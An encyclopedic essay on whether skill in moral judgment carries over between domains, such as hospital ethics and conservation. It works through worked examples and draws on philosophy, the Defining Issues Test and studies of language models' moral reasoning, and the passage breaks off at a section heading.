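# Domain specificity of moral competence: whether skill in one area of ethics carries over to another

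## What it means for moral competence to be tied to a domain

The domain specificity of moral competence is the degree to which skill at moral judgment in one area of practice, such as medicine, does not carry over to others, such as business or the environment. It matters when someone judges moral ability from a few cases of one kind, whether in an ethics exam, a psychologist's questionnaire or a test for language models.

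Suppose a nurse has served on a hospital's ethics committee for fifteen years and is good at it. When a patient refuses a transfusion, she checks that he understands what will happen without it and that the refusal is his own and not his brother's. Colleagues trust her because she often notices a fact that everyone else has missed. Now a conservation agency asks for her advice. Goats that sailors left on an island two centuries ago are eating the last stands of a plant that grows nowhere else, and the agency proposes to shoot all four thousand goats. Neither the goats nor the plant can consent or refuse, and only the goats can suffer. On the ward she hardly ever had to ask what has moral standing, meaning whose good counts for its own sake, because the patient's obviously did. She reasons as clearly about the island as she did about her patients, but it is unclear whether she judges as well.

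One can expect her to do better than a passer-by and still not want her to decide alone. Explaining that attitude requires defining some terms.

### Competence and performance

Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers or acts, on whatever basis. Moral competence is the ability to reach morally appropriate judgments on the basis of the considerations that matter morally. Haas and colleagues drew this distinction in a 2026 paper in *Nature* on testing language models. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they started from Noam Chomsky's contrast between what a speaker knows of a language and how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, told his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand."

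If the nurse opposes the cull because she dislikes guns, and opposing it happens to be right, she has performed well without showing any competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their errors too, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and nobody should credit it with mathematical competence.

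A consideration matters if it would change a competent judge's verdict. In an example from the UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge's verdict would therefore depend on whether the lie protects a party, but not on the day of the week.

Competence in this sense has several parts, and Kilov and colleagues list five. The goats show what each would demand of the nurse:

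- Noticing which features of the situation matter, an ability that goes by the name of moral sensitivity. On the ward she sees at once that the brother is answering for the patient. On the island she would have to see that the season matters, since a goat shot soon after giving birth leaves young to starve.
- Weighing those features. How much suffering among goats is the survival of a plant species worth?
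- Saying why each feature matters. The plant might matter because people treasure it, because other species depend on it, or for its own sake, and the three reasons support different policies.
- Putting the reasons together into a conclusion.
- Knowing when more information is needed, for instance whether a fence would do.

Kilov and colleagues did not design their experiments to test whether these abilities go together in the same judge, so some of them might well carry over without the others. For example, the nurse could know exactly which questions to ask the agency and still have no idea how much weight to give a plant.

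Other writers use "moral competence" differently, which makes the literature easy to misread. Some reserve it for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, a stronger sense that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) separates the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, whereas *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) uses one term for both. The argument about domains concerns understanding and judgment, so it doesn't cover failures to act, such as when a nurse knows what is right but is too tired to do it.

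An older use of the term comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages, and from Georg Lind, who built a test on those stages. In this use, competence means judging consistently by the principles of a given stage. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* describes Lind's test as two dilemmas, one about a doctor and one about workers who break the law. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) also looks for consistency. It checks, among other things, that a language model's verdict stays the same under paraphrase and does not swing back and forth as the stakes rise, almost entirely without a standard of right answers. Both kinds of findings bear on the argument only indirectly, because a person or model can judge consistently and still be wrong.

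### Four meanings of "domain"

Two people can agree that moral competence is domain-specific and mean quite different things by it.

A domain can be a field of applied ethics. In *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?*, Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022) define "domain ethics" as the ethics of a part of society that has its own purpose and its own typical, sometimes idiosyncratic, moral problems. Medicine is their main example. They hold that healing ranks above every other value in medicine, while software engineering, whose products are used throughout society, has no such value to guide it. Their claim about medicine is too strong, since a competent adult may refuse a treatment that would heal. But their general account doesn't depend on that claim, because doctors share a purpose, a professional history and a licensing system, which give medical ethics a structure that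 the ethics of software lacks.

A domain can also be a setting in life, such as a hospital ward, an office or a home. These settings overlap with the fields of ethics but don't match them exactly. A hospital has billing disputes that belong to business ethics, and a farmer who has never studied environmental ethics still faces one of its problems when deciding whether to drain a marsh.

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel instead concluded that moral rules and conventional rules form separate domains of thought. His teacher Kohlberg held that young children lump all rules together and think of a wrong act as one that gets punished. From the 1970s on, Turiel and his collaborators tested this by describing small offences to children and asking whether each act was wrong, whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country, and whether it would still be wrong if the principal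 said there was no rule against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that children usually judged hitting someone without provocation to be wrong whatever the principal said, and explained this by the harm. They judged chewing gum in class to be wrong only where a rule forbids it. Most drew this distinction by their fourth birthday. Turiel's theory also has a third, personal domain for matters that affect nobody else's interests. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* gives the example of choosing one's friends.

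The anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people in non-Western cultures treat many more offences as moral than Turiel's focus on harm, justice and rights allows. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that people can place the same act in different domains, with some seeing abortion as a private decision and others as a moral transgression.

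Wherever the boundary falls, it separates moral questions from other kinds. The transfusion and the goats both raise moral questions, so the finding that four-year-olds can tell morals from manners doesn't show whether skill with transfusions helps with goats. An overview titled *Social Domain Theory* explains that Turiel's approach predicts more inconsistency in a person's judgments across contexts than Kohlberg's does. That inconsistency comes from having to coordinate moral rules with conventional and personal considerations, so the prediction differs from the thesis about hospitals and islands, though the two sound alike.

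Turiel's distinction bears on the thesis in one way, since a person can fail in an unfamiliar field by not seeing that a question is moral. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, arguments against eating animals often appeal to the animals' welfare and rights, while arguments for it often appeal to how normal eating meat is. Someone who treats eating meat purely as a matter of custom never weighs the moral considerations.

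Finally, in moral foundations theory, a domain is a type of moral concern. *Separate and unequal* gives the current list of six: care and harm, equality, proportionality (giving people what their contributions deserve), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. The same concern can arise in different areas of practice. For example, disputes over the last bed in intensive care and over redundancies at a factory can each involve the first three at once.

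In the thesis that moral competence is tied to a domain, a domain is an area of practice with its own typical moral problems, such as a field of applied ethics or a setting in life. The thesis does not depend on what cognitive scientists often mean by "domain specificity", the idea that evolution equipped the mind with specialised learning devices. The nurse's skill could come entirely from fifteen years of meetings and still not carry over outside the hospital.

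### Near and far transfer

Transfer occurs when an ability that someone learned or showed in one domain carries over to another. Schools once taught Latin partly because they believed it strengthened the mind for everything else. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued instead that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements.

Near transfer occurs between tasks that have a lot in common. If the nurse moves to a children's ward, parents will make decisions that patients used to make, but most of her concerns will still be consent, pain and the likely course of an illness. Far transfer occurs between tasks that have little in common, such as those on the ward and the island. The difference is a matter of degree, and how alike two tasks look is a poor guide to how much they share. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems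 in Complex AI Systems* (2026), citing 1980 work by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, notes that skills often fail to carry over even between situations that look alike on the surface. A veterinary clinic, for example, looks like a small hospital and uses consent forms, but the owner consents on the animal's behalf.

Skill at an old task can also make someone worse at a new one, which psychologists call negative transfer. A driver used to a manual gearbox, for example, presses for a clutch that isn't there in an automatic. The nurse might treat each goat as a patient and never consider the plant. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* describes a similar effect in medicine, where surgeons and internists who saw identical cases each favoured their own specialty's kind of treatment. Those were clinical judgments, not ethical ones, so they show only that training can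 shape how an expert frames a problem.

### Three strengths of the thesis

People who deny that moral competence carries over may be making any of three claims.

- Weak: success in one domain does not guarantee success in another.
- Middle: success in one domain predicts success elsewhere poorly.
- Strong: nothing carries over.

The weak thesis can be true when the middle thesis is false. Suppose a hundred people do well on hospital cases and a hundred do badly, and that ninety of the first group and fifty of the second do well on conservation cases. The ten people who do well on hospital cases but not on conservation cases are enough to make the weak thesis true. The middle thesis is false, because you can use people's hospital results to predict much about their conservation results. If only fifty-five of the first group did well on conservation cases, the middle thesis would be true as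 well.

Libert and colleagues report a result of the middle kind. They placed nine language models in three simulated jobs: monitoring a chemical leak, selling upgrades to a confused elderly customer, and answering questions about a bank's data policy. A model's success in one job did not predict its competence in another. They used only three scenarios, and by competence they mean the consistency described above.

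The strong thesis is about causes, so counts like the ones above can't settle it. The ninety might have succeeded in both areas because their school taught medical and environmental ethics as separate subjects. Success in one area would then still predict success in the other, even though no skill had carried over. But the strong thesis is false if even one ability carries over. Anyone who accepts that spotting a contradiction is part of moral competence, and that a person who can do it in medical cases can also do it in environmental ones, must therefore reject the strong thesis.

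### The argument in six steps

The case for testing moral competence domain by domain begins with general reasoning skill, the ability to draw sound inferences, spot inconsistency and weigh evidence on any subject.

1. Moral competence requires more than general reasoning skill.
2. Part of what it further requires differs between domains.
3. Having that part for one domain does not bring it for another.
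4. So success in one domain does not guarantee success in another.
5. An ethics test samples only some domains.
6. So its score supports conclusions about those domains only, unless transfer is shown separately.

Step 1 makes all three theses possible, but accepting it doesn't require accepting any of them. If competence were only general reasoning skill, the nurse would need only to learn some facts about goats.

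Step 2 concerns only part of what moral competence further requires, so a single ingredient that medicine demands and conservation doesn't, or the reverse, is enough to support it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, points to some things that might differ between domains. For medicine it cites Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), and for autonomous weapons it cites rules of engagement and the laws of armed conflict. A defender of the strong thesis would have to replace "part of what it further requires" with "everything it requires", and would then face the objection from general reasoning skill again.

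Most of the ambiguity is in step 3, where "does not bring" can mean "does not always bring", "seldom brings" or "never brings". No step requires "never brings". "Does not always bring" is enough for step 4, which is the weak thesis. "Seldom brings" points towards the middle thesis, although people might acquire the separate parts together for some other reason, as the pupils of that school did.

Step 5 is a claim about tests and does not depend on any of the three theses. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that their twelve cases "do not span the full moral domain" and centre on dilemmas between individuals. A test with more questions does not necessarily cover more domains. The 69 papers on language models that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed use anything from 8 vignettes in medical ethics to more than 97,000 cases that are all variants of the trolley problem, a puzzle about diverting a runaway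 tram so that it kills fewer people.

If step 6 means that a score is no useful evidence about competence in other domains, it needs the middle thesis. The weak thesis only rules out treating a high score as proof of competence elsewhere, and a score can be good evidence without being proof. Step 6 can also be read more modestly, as a rule that nobody may assume hospital scores predict conservation scores until somebody has checked how well they do. The weak thesis is enough to motivate that rule, and the closing words about showing transfer separately suggest this reading. The check would not have to show transfer, though, because a reliable correlation would justify the prediction whatever its cause. One could give the nurse and a few dozen other committee members a set of conservation cases and see whether the people who judge hospital cases best also judge these best.

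## Whether general reasoning skill is enough for moral competence

Step 1 holds that moral competence requires more than general reasoning skill. This is too easy to defend if knowing ordinary facts counts as part of moral competence. Nobody can judge the cull well without knowing how fast goats breed, and they can't work that out by reasoning alone. The stronger claim, which is worth testing, is that someone could reason superbly, know every ordinary fact about the island, and still judge the cull badly.

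### Moral premises

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be done without explaining how they got there. For example, if four thousand goats are eating the last plants of a species, and shooting the goats would save the plants, it follows that the goats ought to be shot only if we add a moral premise, perhaps that the survival of a species matters more than the lives of the goats. A person who rejects that premise may be morally mistaken, but she contradicts neither herself nor the facts. Two people could therefore reason flawlessly from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. Since they can't both be right, flawless reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct moral conclusion.

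The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that Hume's rule, as people usually state it, is false. From "the patient is asleep" it follows that either the patient is asleep or the surgeon ought to resign. The conclusion contains an "ought" and the premise doesn't. But the inference would be just as valid with any other words after the "or", so it gives the surgeon no reason to resign. A defender of Hume can restrict the rule to cases where replacing the moral words in the conclusion with arbitrary others would make the argument invalid.

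More importantly, the rule concerns only deduction. No set of hospital records logically entails that smoking causes cancer, yet people who weighed the evidence well concluded that it does. Perhaps a good reasoner can arrive at moral premises in a similar way, by looking for principles that explain her verdicts on particular cases and, when a principle and a verdict conflict, revising whichever seems less credible. Philosophers call this the search for reflective equilibrium. But the method needs some verdicts to start from, so a reasoner with no moral convictions would have nothing to revise.

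Hardly anyone is in that position. The nurse and the head of the conservation agency both think that suffering is bad and that wanton destruction is wrong. The argument from premises may show that reasoning is insufficient in principle, but it explains few of people's actual mistakes, because people who share the same premises still judge the same case differently.

### Noticing what matters

Suppose a tax lawyer joins the nurse's ethics committee. He does as well as she does on any test of logic or evidence, and he accepts the same principles, including that a patient of sound mind decides what happens to his own body. They both read the file of an eighty-one-year-old man with gangrene in his left foot, which the surgeons want to amputate. When the doctor asked him about the pain, his daughter said it kept him awake. When the doctor asked whether he understood the operation, she said the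 two of them had talked it through. She also answered the question about where he would live afterwards, and he signed the form.

The lawyer reasons that the surgeons should go ahead because the patient knows what the operation involves, has agreed to it, and will probably die without it. The nurse notices that the patient has not answered a single question in four pages, and she asks for somebody to speak to him alone. When she explains why, the lawyer agrees immediately. He already had the principle and could apply it without help, but he lacked moral sensitivity.

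*Mistakes We Make* (2002), a dissertation on failures of this sort, divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision. The lawyer deliberated competently, but on a description of the case that left out its most important fact. Lawrence Blum argues in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that being impartial, principled and good at deliberating may be of no use to a person who doesn't see the moral character of the situation she faces.

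Blum builds on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. In her best-known example, a woman thinks her son's wife common and noisy, but hides it so well that nobody could fault her behaviour. She then makes herself look again, as fairly as she can, and comes to find the younger woman unaffected and cheerful. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so no new conduct of hers can explain the change. The mother-in-law has done moral work just by paying attention. The example also gives some support to the view that general reasoning skill is enough, because the mother-in-law begins by admitting that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and good reasoners on any subject correct for their own biases.

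In 1979, John McDowell argued that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires in each situation. He thought nobody could write that sensitivity down as a set of rules, in part because the same feature can call for different responses in different situations. If he is right, a clever person who lacks the sensitivity can't make up for it by memorising rules for being kind.

One can object that the lawyer isn't such a good reasoner after all, since general reasoning skill includes weighing evidence, and a daughter's word is weaker evidence of what a man wants than his own. A careful auditor with no interest in ethics might have spotted that, but only if she was already asking what the man himself wanted. His file contains hundreds of facts, and nobody can weigh them all. An auditor looking for billing fraud could notice that the daughter does all the talking and conclude only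 that she is a helpful informant. Seeing a problem there requires knowing that it matters whose decision this is, and also thinking of it unprompted, which the lawyer didn't do despite knowing that it mattered.

Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, considers whether this is perception or very fast inference by comparing moral perception with perceiving another person's emotion. Step 1 doesn't depend on the answer. Even if the nurse unconsciously infers that the daughter may be deciding for her father, she still began from the right fact, whereas the lawyer, who draws inferences just as well, began from other facts.

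### The rationalist reply

Rationalists about ethics think both arguments treat reasoning as only a way to draw conclusions from given premises. They think reasoning can also produce and correct moral premises.

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles, which he called maxims, that they could will everyone to follow. A man might plan to borrow money on a promise he won't keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan works only if the lender believes him. He therefore can't consistently will that everyone act as he does. Kant thinks this rules out the false promise without first assuming that lying is wrong, which would answer Hume directly.

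Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. A man who wants to justify his conduct to the rest of his tribe can't just say that it benefits him, because that gives the others no reason to accept it. He has to offer reasons that treat his own interests as no more important than theirs. But then somebody can ask why the tribe's interests should count for more than those of outsiders, and appealing to membership in the tribe is no better than the man's appeal to his own benefit. The same question arises about animals, since anyone who objects to a dog's pain but not a goat's has to explain the difference.

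This is a serious objection to the thesis that moral competence is domain-specific. If Singer is right, the nurse could get from concern for her patients to concern for the goats by reasoning alone, with no training in environmental ethics.

Michael Smith makes a more ambitious claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, a person has a reason to do, roughly, what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, which includes having coherent desires. He expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, the two reasoners who disagreed about the cull could not both have been flawless, because the one with the mistaken premise must have had incoherent desires or missed some information.

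Moral sensitivity may still be needed, because consistency rarely dictates which attitude to change. Someone who cares about dogs but not goats can become consistent by caring about goats or by ceasing to care about dogs. Singer can answer that few people are willing to give up their concern for themselves and their families, so consistency mostly pushes them to extend that concern to others. That seems right, and it gives reasoning real influence over whose suffering counts. But it helps less with the plant, which doesn't suffer, because impartiality between interests can't settle whether a plant has interests of the kind that count.

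Smith's reply has a different weakness. Even if fully rational people would converge, they would need perfectly coherent desires and all the relevant information, which no known person has. General reasoning skill, in the sense that matters for step 1, varies in degree among people, and a test can measure it. Someone could have more of it than anyone else alive and still be far from Smith's ideal.

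The lawyer is an even harder case for the rationalist. His maxim, to approve operations that will save the lives of patients who have agreed to them, passes Kant's test. But he needed to examine a different maxim, about approving operations on patients whose relatives speak for them, and the test doesn't determine which description of his act he should submit to it. Kant made a similar point when he observed that a doctor may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them, since any rule for applying rules would itself need applying. He thought that practice could sharpen this kind of judgment but that instruction could not supply it. Barbara Herman, a modern Kantian, concludes that people must learn what she calls rules of moral salience as they grow up, before they have anything to put to the test.

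A rationalist can still say that reasoning teaches people what to notice. The embarrassed lawyer may work out that he should always check who is speaking, and next time he will notice. Some of the nurse's apparent sensitivity may well come from reasoning she did years ago. But somebody had to point out the daughter to the lawyer before he could reason about her. Reasoning therefore seems to do more in ethics than Hume allowed, particularly in deciding whose interests count, but it does not seem to remove the need for sensitivity.

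### The parallel dispute over critical thinking

Educators have debated a similar question without focusing on ethics. In the 1970s, many schools and colleges began to teach thinking skills as a separate subject. John McPeck attacked the movement in his 1981 book *Critical Thinking and Education*. He argued that thinking is always about something in particular, so there is no general skill for such a course to teach. He thought students should learn to think critically about history in history lessons and about chemistry in chemistry lessons.

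Harvey Siegel and Richard Paul replied that writing, like thinking, is always about something, yet people teach it as a general skill, at least up to a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, McPeck never explained why thinking should be different. The encyclopedia distinguishes three claims that people in the dispute tend to conflate.

- It is a conceptual truth that every critical thinking ability belongs to a subject. This was McPeck's official view, and it looks false, since people can learn to spot a confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions on any topic.
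- The norms of good thinking vary between fields. To some extent they obviously do. Solving a differential equation has little in common with deciding whether a painting is a genuine Picasso. But Robert Ennis, the best-known defender of general critical thinking, objected that "field" is a vague notion and that some principles, such as testing a hypothesis by its consequences, hold across many fields.
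- As a matter of observed fact, someone who thinks critically in one area won't necessarily do so in another. Only evidence can settle this, and the encyclopedia calls for better studies of what makes transfer more likely.

*The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction*, an appendix to a teaching handbook, defends general instruction by comparing it to golf practice. A player who learns her swing on the practice tee can use it on any course, while one who learns on a single course may become too used to its peculiarities. The comparison is fair for skills like spotting a bad argument. But golf courses resemble one another far more than a ward resembles an island, so the analogy mostly illustrates near transfer.

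Others think less depends on whether reasoning is a single general skill. Jonathan Adler accepts that it isn't, but denies that McPeck's conclusion about courses follows. Davies thinks that general versus subject-specific skills is a false choice. The classroom evidence doesn't require a choice either. In a meta-analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, students gained most when they were taught critical thinking both in separate lessons and within their other subjects, but the advantage over either approach alone could have been due to chance.

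Step 1 holds whether McPeck or Ennis is right. If McPeck is right, moral competence cannot consist in general reasoning skill, because there is no such skill. But the same would be true of competence in chemistry, so this would not set ethics apart. If Ennis is right, general skills exist, but he never thought they were enough for good judgment about people. In 1996 he added a disposition to care about the dignity and worth of every person to his list of what a critical thinker needs. He wrote that an education that developed critical thinking without this disposition "would be deficient and perhaps dangerous".

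Both sides also agree that thinking critically about a topic requires background knowledge of it, so both would say the nurse needs to learn about goats and island plants. Ennis's remark is more useful for step 1 because he believed in general reasoning skill and the remark concerns something other than factual knowledge.

### The Defining Issues Test and verbal ability

The case of the lawyer is a hypothetical in which two people reason equally well but one has better moral judgment. If moral judgment and general ability always rose and fell together in real people, such pairs would be rare, and step 1 might be true but matter little. Psychologists have used a test to try to find out how closely the two are related.

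James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s from Kohlberg's theory. It presents six dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug for his wife. For each dilemma, people rate twelve questions by moral importance and rank the top four. They score high if they favour questions that appeal to ideals everyone affected could share and debate, rather than questions about personal stakes or upholding existing rules.

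Verbal ability might inflate the score because the questions are fragments of arguments. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* that people give a low rating to any fragment that makes no sense to them. A teenager who can't follow a question about the basis of social cooperation will therefore rate it low, whatever she thinks about stealing drugs.

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, addressed this question in two independent studies of adolescents from the top 0.5 per cent in intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the test than peers of average ability, and even than college freshmen four to five years older. Verbal ability appeared to explain their lead, while none of the other psychological variables examined did. The researchers did not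 confirm that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and they advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

Stephen Thoma, Darcia Narvaez, Rest and Pitt Derryberry answered in 1999 with a review of more than twenty studies. As Rest and colleagues summarise it, scores on the Defining Issues Test improve predictions based on verbal ability and general intelligence. For example, a vocabulary test alone might account for 9 per cent of the differences in people's opinions about the rights of the accused, and the two tests together for 17 per cent. The Defining Issues Test would then have added 8 percentage points. If it were only a rougher measure of vocabulary, and the vocabulary test were perfectly accurate, it would have added nothing.

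The answer is somewhat weaker because vocabulary tests aren't perfectly accurate. Two imperfect tests of the same ability usually predict better together than either does alone, so adding a second test can improve prediction slightly even when it measures nothing new. Three of the review's four authors also helped develop or revise the Defining Issues Test, so it would be good to see the same result from researchers with less stake in the test.

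Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores in samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates. Scores correlate at about 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, and in the 0.60s with measures of moral comprehension. One review found significant links with 32 of 47 measures, mostly of helpful behaviour and good professional decisions. All these figures include any contribution from verbal ability. The link with professional decisions comes closest to evidence of moral competence. The link with political attitudes is much weaker evidence, unless one already knows which attitudes are correct.

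Both sides may be right, because they asked different questions. Verbal ability could explain why gifted teenagers score so high, and the test could still measure something besides verbal ability in adults of more ordinary ability.

Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, found no significant relation between intelligence and moral development in younger children. They gave 129 German children aged six to eight an intelligence test that used figures instead of words, and told them four stories about everyday wrongdoing. They had expected the more intelligent children to be ahead, and their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly modest relation, but none of the stories showed one. This fits the suspicion that the link between intelligence and scores on the Defining Issues Test depends on verbal ability, although the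 children were also younger and the researchers counted moral emotions and motivation as part of moral development. Earlier studies of adolescents, which Beißert and Hasselhorn review, mostly found gifted students ahead. Language models provide a rough parallel to the German result, since their scores in mathematics and science did not predict their moral reasoning on the MoReBench test.

None of this research tests for the lawyer's failure. The Defining Issues Test lists the considerations for people to rank by importance, so nobody has to notice anything. If the ward file had ended with the question "Does it matter that the daughter gave all the answers?", the lawyer would have ranked it first. Rest treated moral sensitivity and moral judgment as separate components of moral behaviour. So step 1 could still be true even if the test measured only verbal ability. The best support for step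 1 is still the argument from noticing, which rests on cases that most people will recognise from their own lives but that nobody in these studies set out to measure.

### From step 1 to step 2

Even if step 1 holds, the part of moral competence that goes beyond reasoning might be the same everywhere. Someone who notices a daughter speaking for her father on a hospital ward may also notice a son answering for his mother in a bank, or that only the foreman on a farm talks to the labour inspector. The care for every person's dignity that Ennis wanted critical thinkers to have is not specific to medicine either. The Defining Issues Test also provides a little evidence of generality. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) replaced the test's ageing dilemmas with new ones, and this made little difference to how well the test worked, though both sets mostly concern how a society should organise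 itself.

If the missing part is general in this way, the nurse still has it on the island and only needs to learn the facts. Step 2 contradicts this and needs its own argument.

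## Whether moral reasons keep their force from one domain to another

Suppose a nurse plays poker and bets heavily on worthless hands so that her friends will think she holds aces. When she represents her colleagues in pay talks, she tells the hospital's negotiator that they won't accept less than 5 per cent, although they have told her they would take 4. When a patient asks what his scan showed, she says "nothing", although the report describes a tumour. All three are deceptions, but hardly anyone minds the first, people disagree about the second, and the third is a serious wrong.

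Step 2 is the claim that part of what moral competence requires beyond general reasoning skill differs between domains. Deception seems to support this claim, because someone who had learned how much deception matters only from cases involving patients would misjudge how much it matters in poker. How strongly deception supports the claim depends on why the three cases differ.

### Holism about reasons

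The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. He thinks this is true of reasons of every kind. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In one of his moral examples, you have borrowed a book from a friend, which gives you a reason to return it to him. If you then discover that he stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to give it back to him.

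A reason that disappears is different from one that remains but is outweighed. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* describes the more traditional picture, in which each principle of common morality picks out a property that matters morally, although other norms can override it. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may stop at a bad traffic accident on the way. The promise still counts, and presumably he owes his friend a phone call. If bluffing at poker worked like that, each bluff would be slightly wrong, and the fun of the game would have to make up for it. That is hard to believe, since no player owes her opponents an apology for bluffing.

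Shelly Kagan's 1988 paper "The Additive Fallacy" criticizes a common way of drawing moral lessons from cases. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Their conduct seems equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Kagan objects that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. Rachels's conclusion follows only if each factor adds the same amount to an act's overall moral status, whatever other factors are present, but factors might combine differently, for instance by multiplication.

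To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the nurse's deceptions would do 5 units of good, and deceiving a patient counts 10 against an act. If factors simply add up, deception counts 10 against an act everywhere, and all three of her deceptions total minus 5. Suppose instead that we must first multiply the 10 by how far the other person is entitled to rely on her word, which is 1 for the patient, 0.3 for the negotiator and 0 for the poker player. The lie to the patient still totals minus 5, but the bluff in the pay talks totals plus 2 and the bluff at poker plus 5.

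Patients are nearly always entitled to rely on what a nurse tells them, so on the ward the multiplier is nearly always 1 and both formulas give the same verdicts. If two nurses each applied a different formula without error to fifteen years of hospital cases, nobody could tell from their verdicts which nurse used which formula. The nurse with the wrong formula would never have met a case that showed her the mistake. The two would start to disagree only in a domain where the multiplier changes.

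I think this is the best general argument for step 2, but it needs two qualifications. Holism is a view about cases, and one domain contains many different cases. A woman with dementia may ask every morning where her husband is, and each time staff truthfully tell her that he died, she hears it as news. Many nurses would tell her something gentler. If reasons changed like this from one patient to the next, experience on the ward would help no more with the next patient than with the island. Holism supports domain specificity only if the conditions that change a reason's force stay fairly constant within a domain and differ between domains.

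The other qualification is that some reasons, fully described, may keep their force in every domain. Roger Crisp argues that ultimate reasons, the ones that explain why an act is right or wrong, always count the same way. For example, the fact that an act deceives someone who is entitled to rely on your word might count against it at the card table, in the pay talks and on the ward. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge add that holism is compatible with moral principles, since a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. If they are right, a person who had grasped the full principle could apply it in any domain, but she would still have to recognise who is entitled to rely on her word in a place she has never worked.

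### Three explanations of the difference

At least three things could explain why deception is worse on a hospital ward than in a card game, and each implies that a different amount of moral skill would carry over from one setting to the other.

- The domains have different basic norms. Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968 that business resembles poker and has its own ethics, so that ordinary standards of honesty don't apply to it. If so, the nurse's grasp of honesty on the ward is no help to her in the pay talks, and she has to learn the norms there as she once learned the rules of poker. This part of her competence would not transfer at all.
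- The domains share a norm but specify it differently. Henry Richardson introduced this idea in a 1990 paper on resolving concrete ethical problems. To specify a norm is to narrow it by adding clauses about when, where, how or to whom it applies, while keeping to the point of the original. "Do not deceive people" might become "do not deceive patients about their health" on the ward and "do not lie about the facts, though you may conceal the lowest offer you would take" in the pay talks. The nurse would start with the general norm and some idea of what it is for, and would have to learn the rest. One would expect partial transfer, with her mistakes concentrated where the two specifications differ.
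- The domains share a norm, fully specified, and only the facts differ. Perhaps it is always wrong to mislead people who haven't accepted the risk of being misled, and poker players have accepted it whereas patients haven't. Then she would need only a briefing, and after it she should judge as well in the pay talks as on the ward.

One could test this by giving negotiation cases to three groups of nurses who are equally good at hospital cases. The first group gets no help, the second gets a briefing on what negotiators expect of each other and what each side stands to lose, and the third gets the briefing and the accepted rules about bluffing. If the second group judges as well as experienced negotiators, the two domains differ in their facts. If only the third group does, they probably differ in their norms. To find out whether those norms are new or are hospital norms specified differently,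 one could check whether the nurses who best understand why honesty matters on the ward are also the best at working out the bluffing rules for themselves. If the two sets of norms had nothing in common, that understanding shouldn't help.

Carr's explanation is the least convincing. Poker players agreed to play, but many people have to bargain for their wages. Even in pay talks, it would be wrong for the nurse to invent figures on staff injuries.

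The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a comment on the rules adds that statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count. This can be read as specifying what honesty requires of negotiators or as describing what negotiators take each other to mean. On the second reading, the nurse's 5 per cent hardly deceives anyone.

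If the explanation is specification, the nurse may not be able to get from the general norm to the right specification by reasoning alone, because several narrower norms can fit the purpose of the same general one. Pereira Sáez, in *Principlism*, similarly questions whether Beauchamp and Childress's method of specifying and balancing the four principles follows naturally from a morality that everyone shares. Some principles may also be hard to specify at all for a new domain, as respect for autonomy is for plants.

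### Rhodes against common morality

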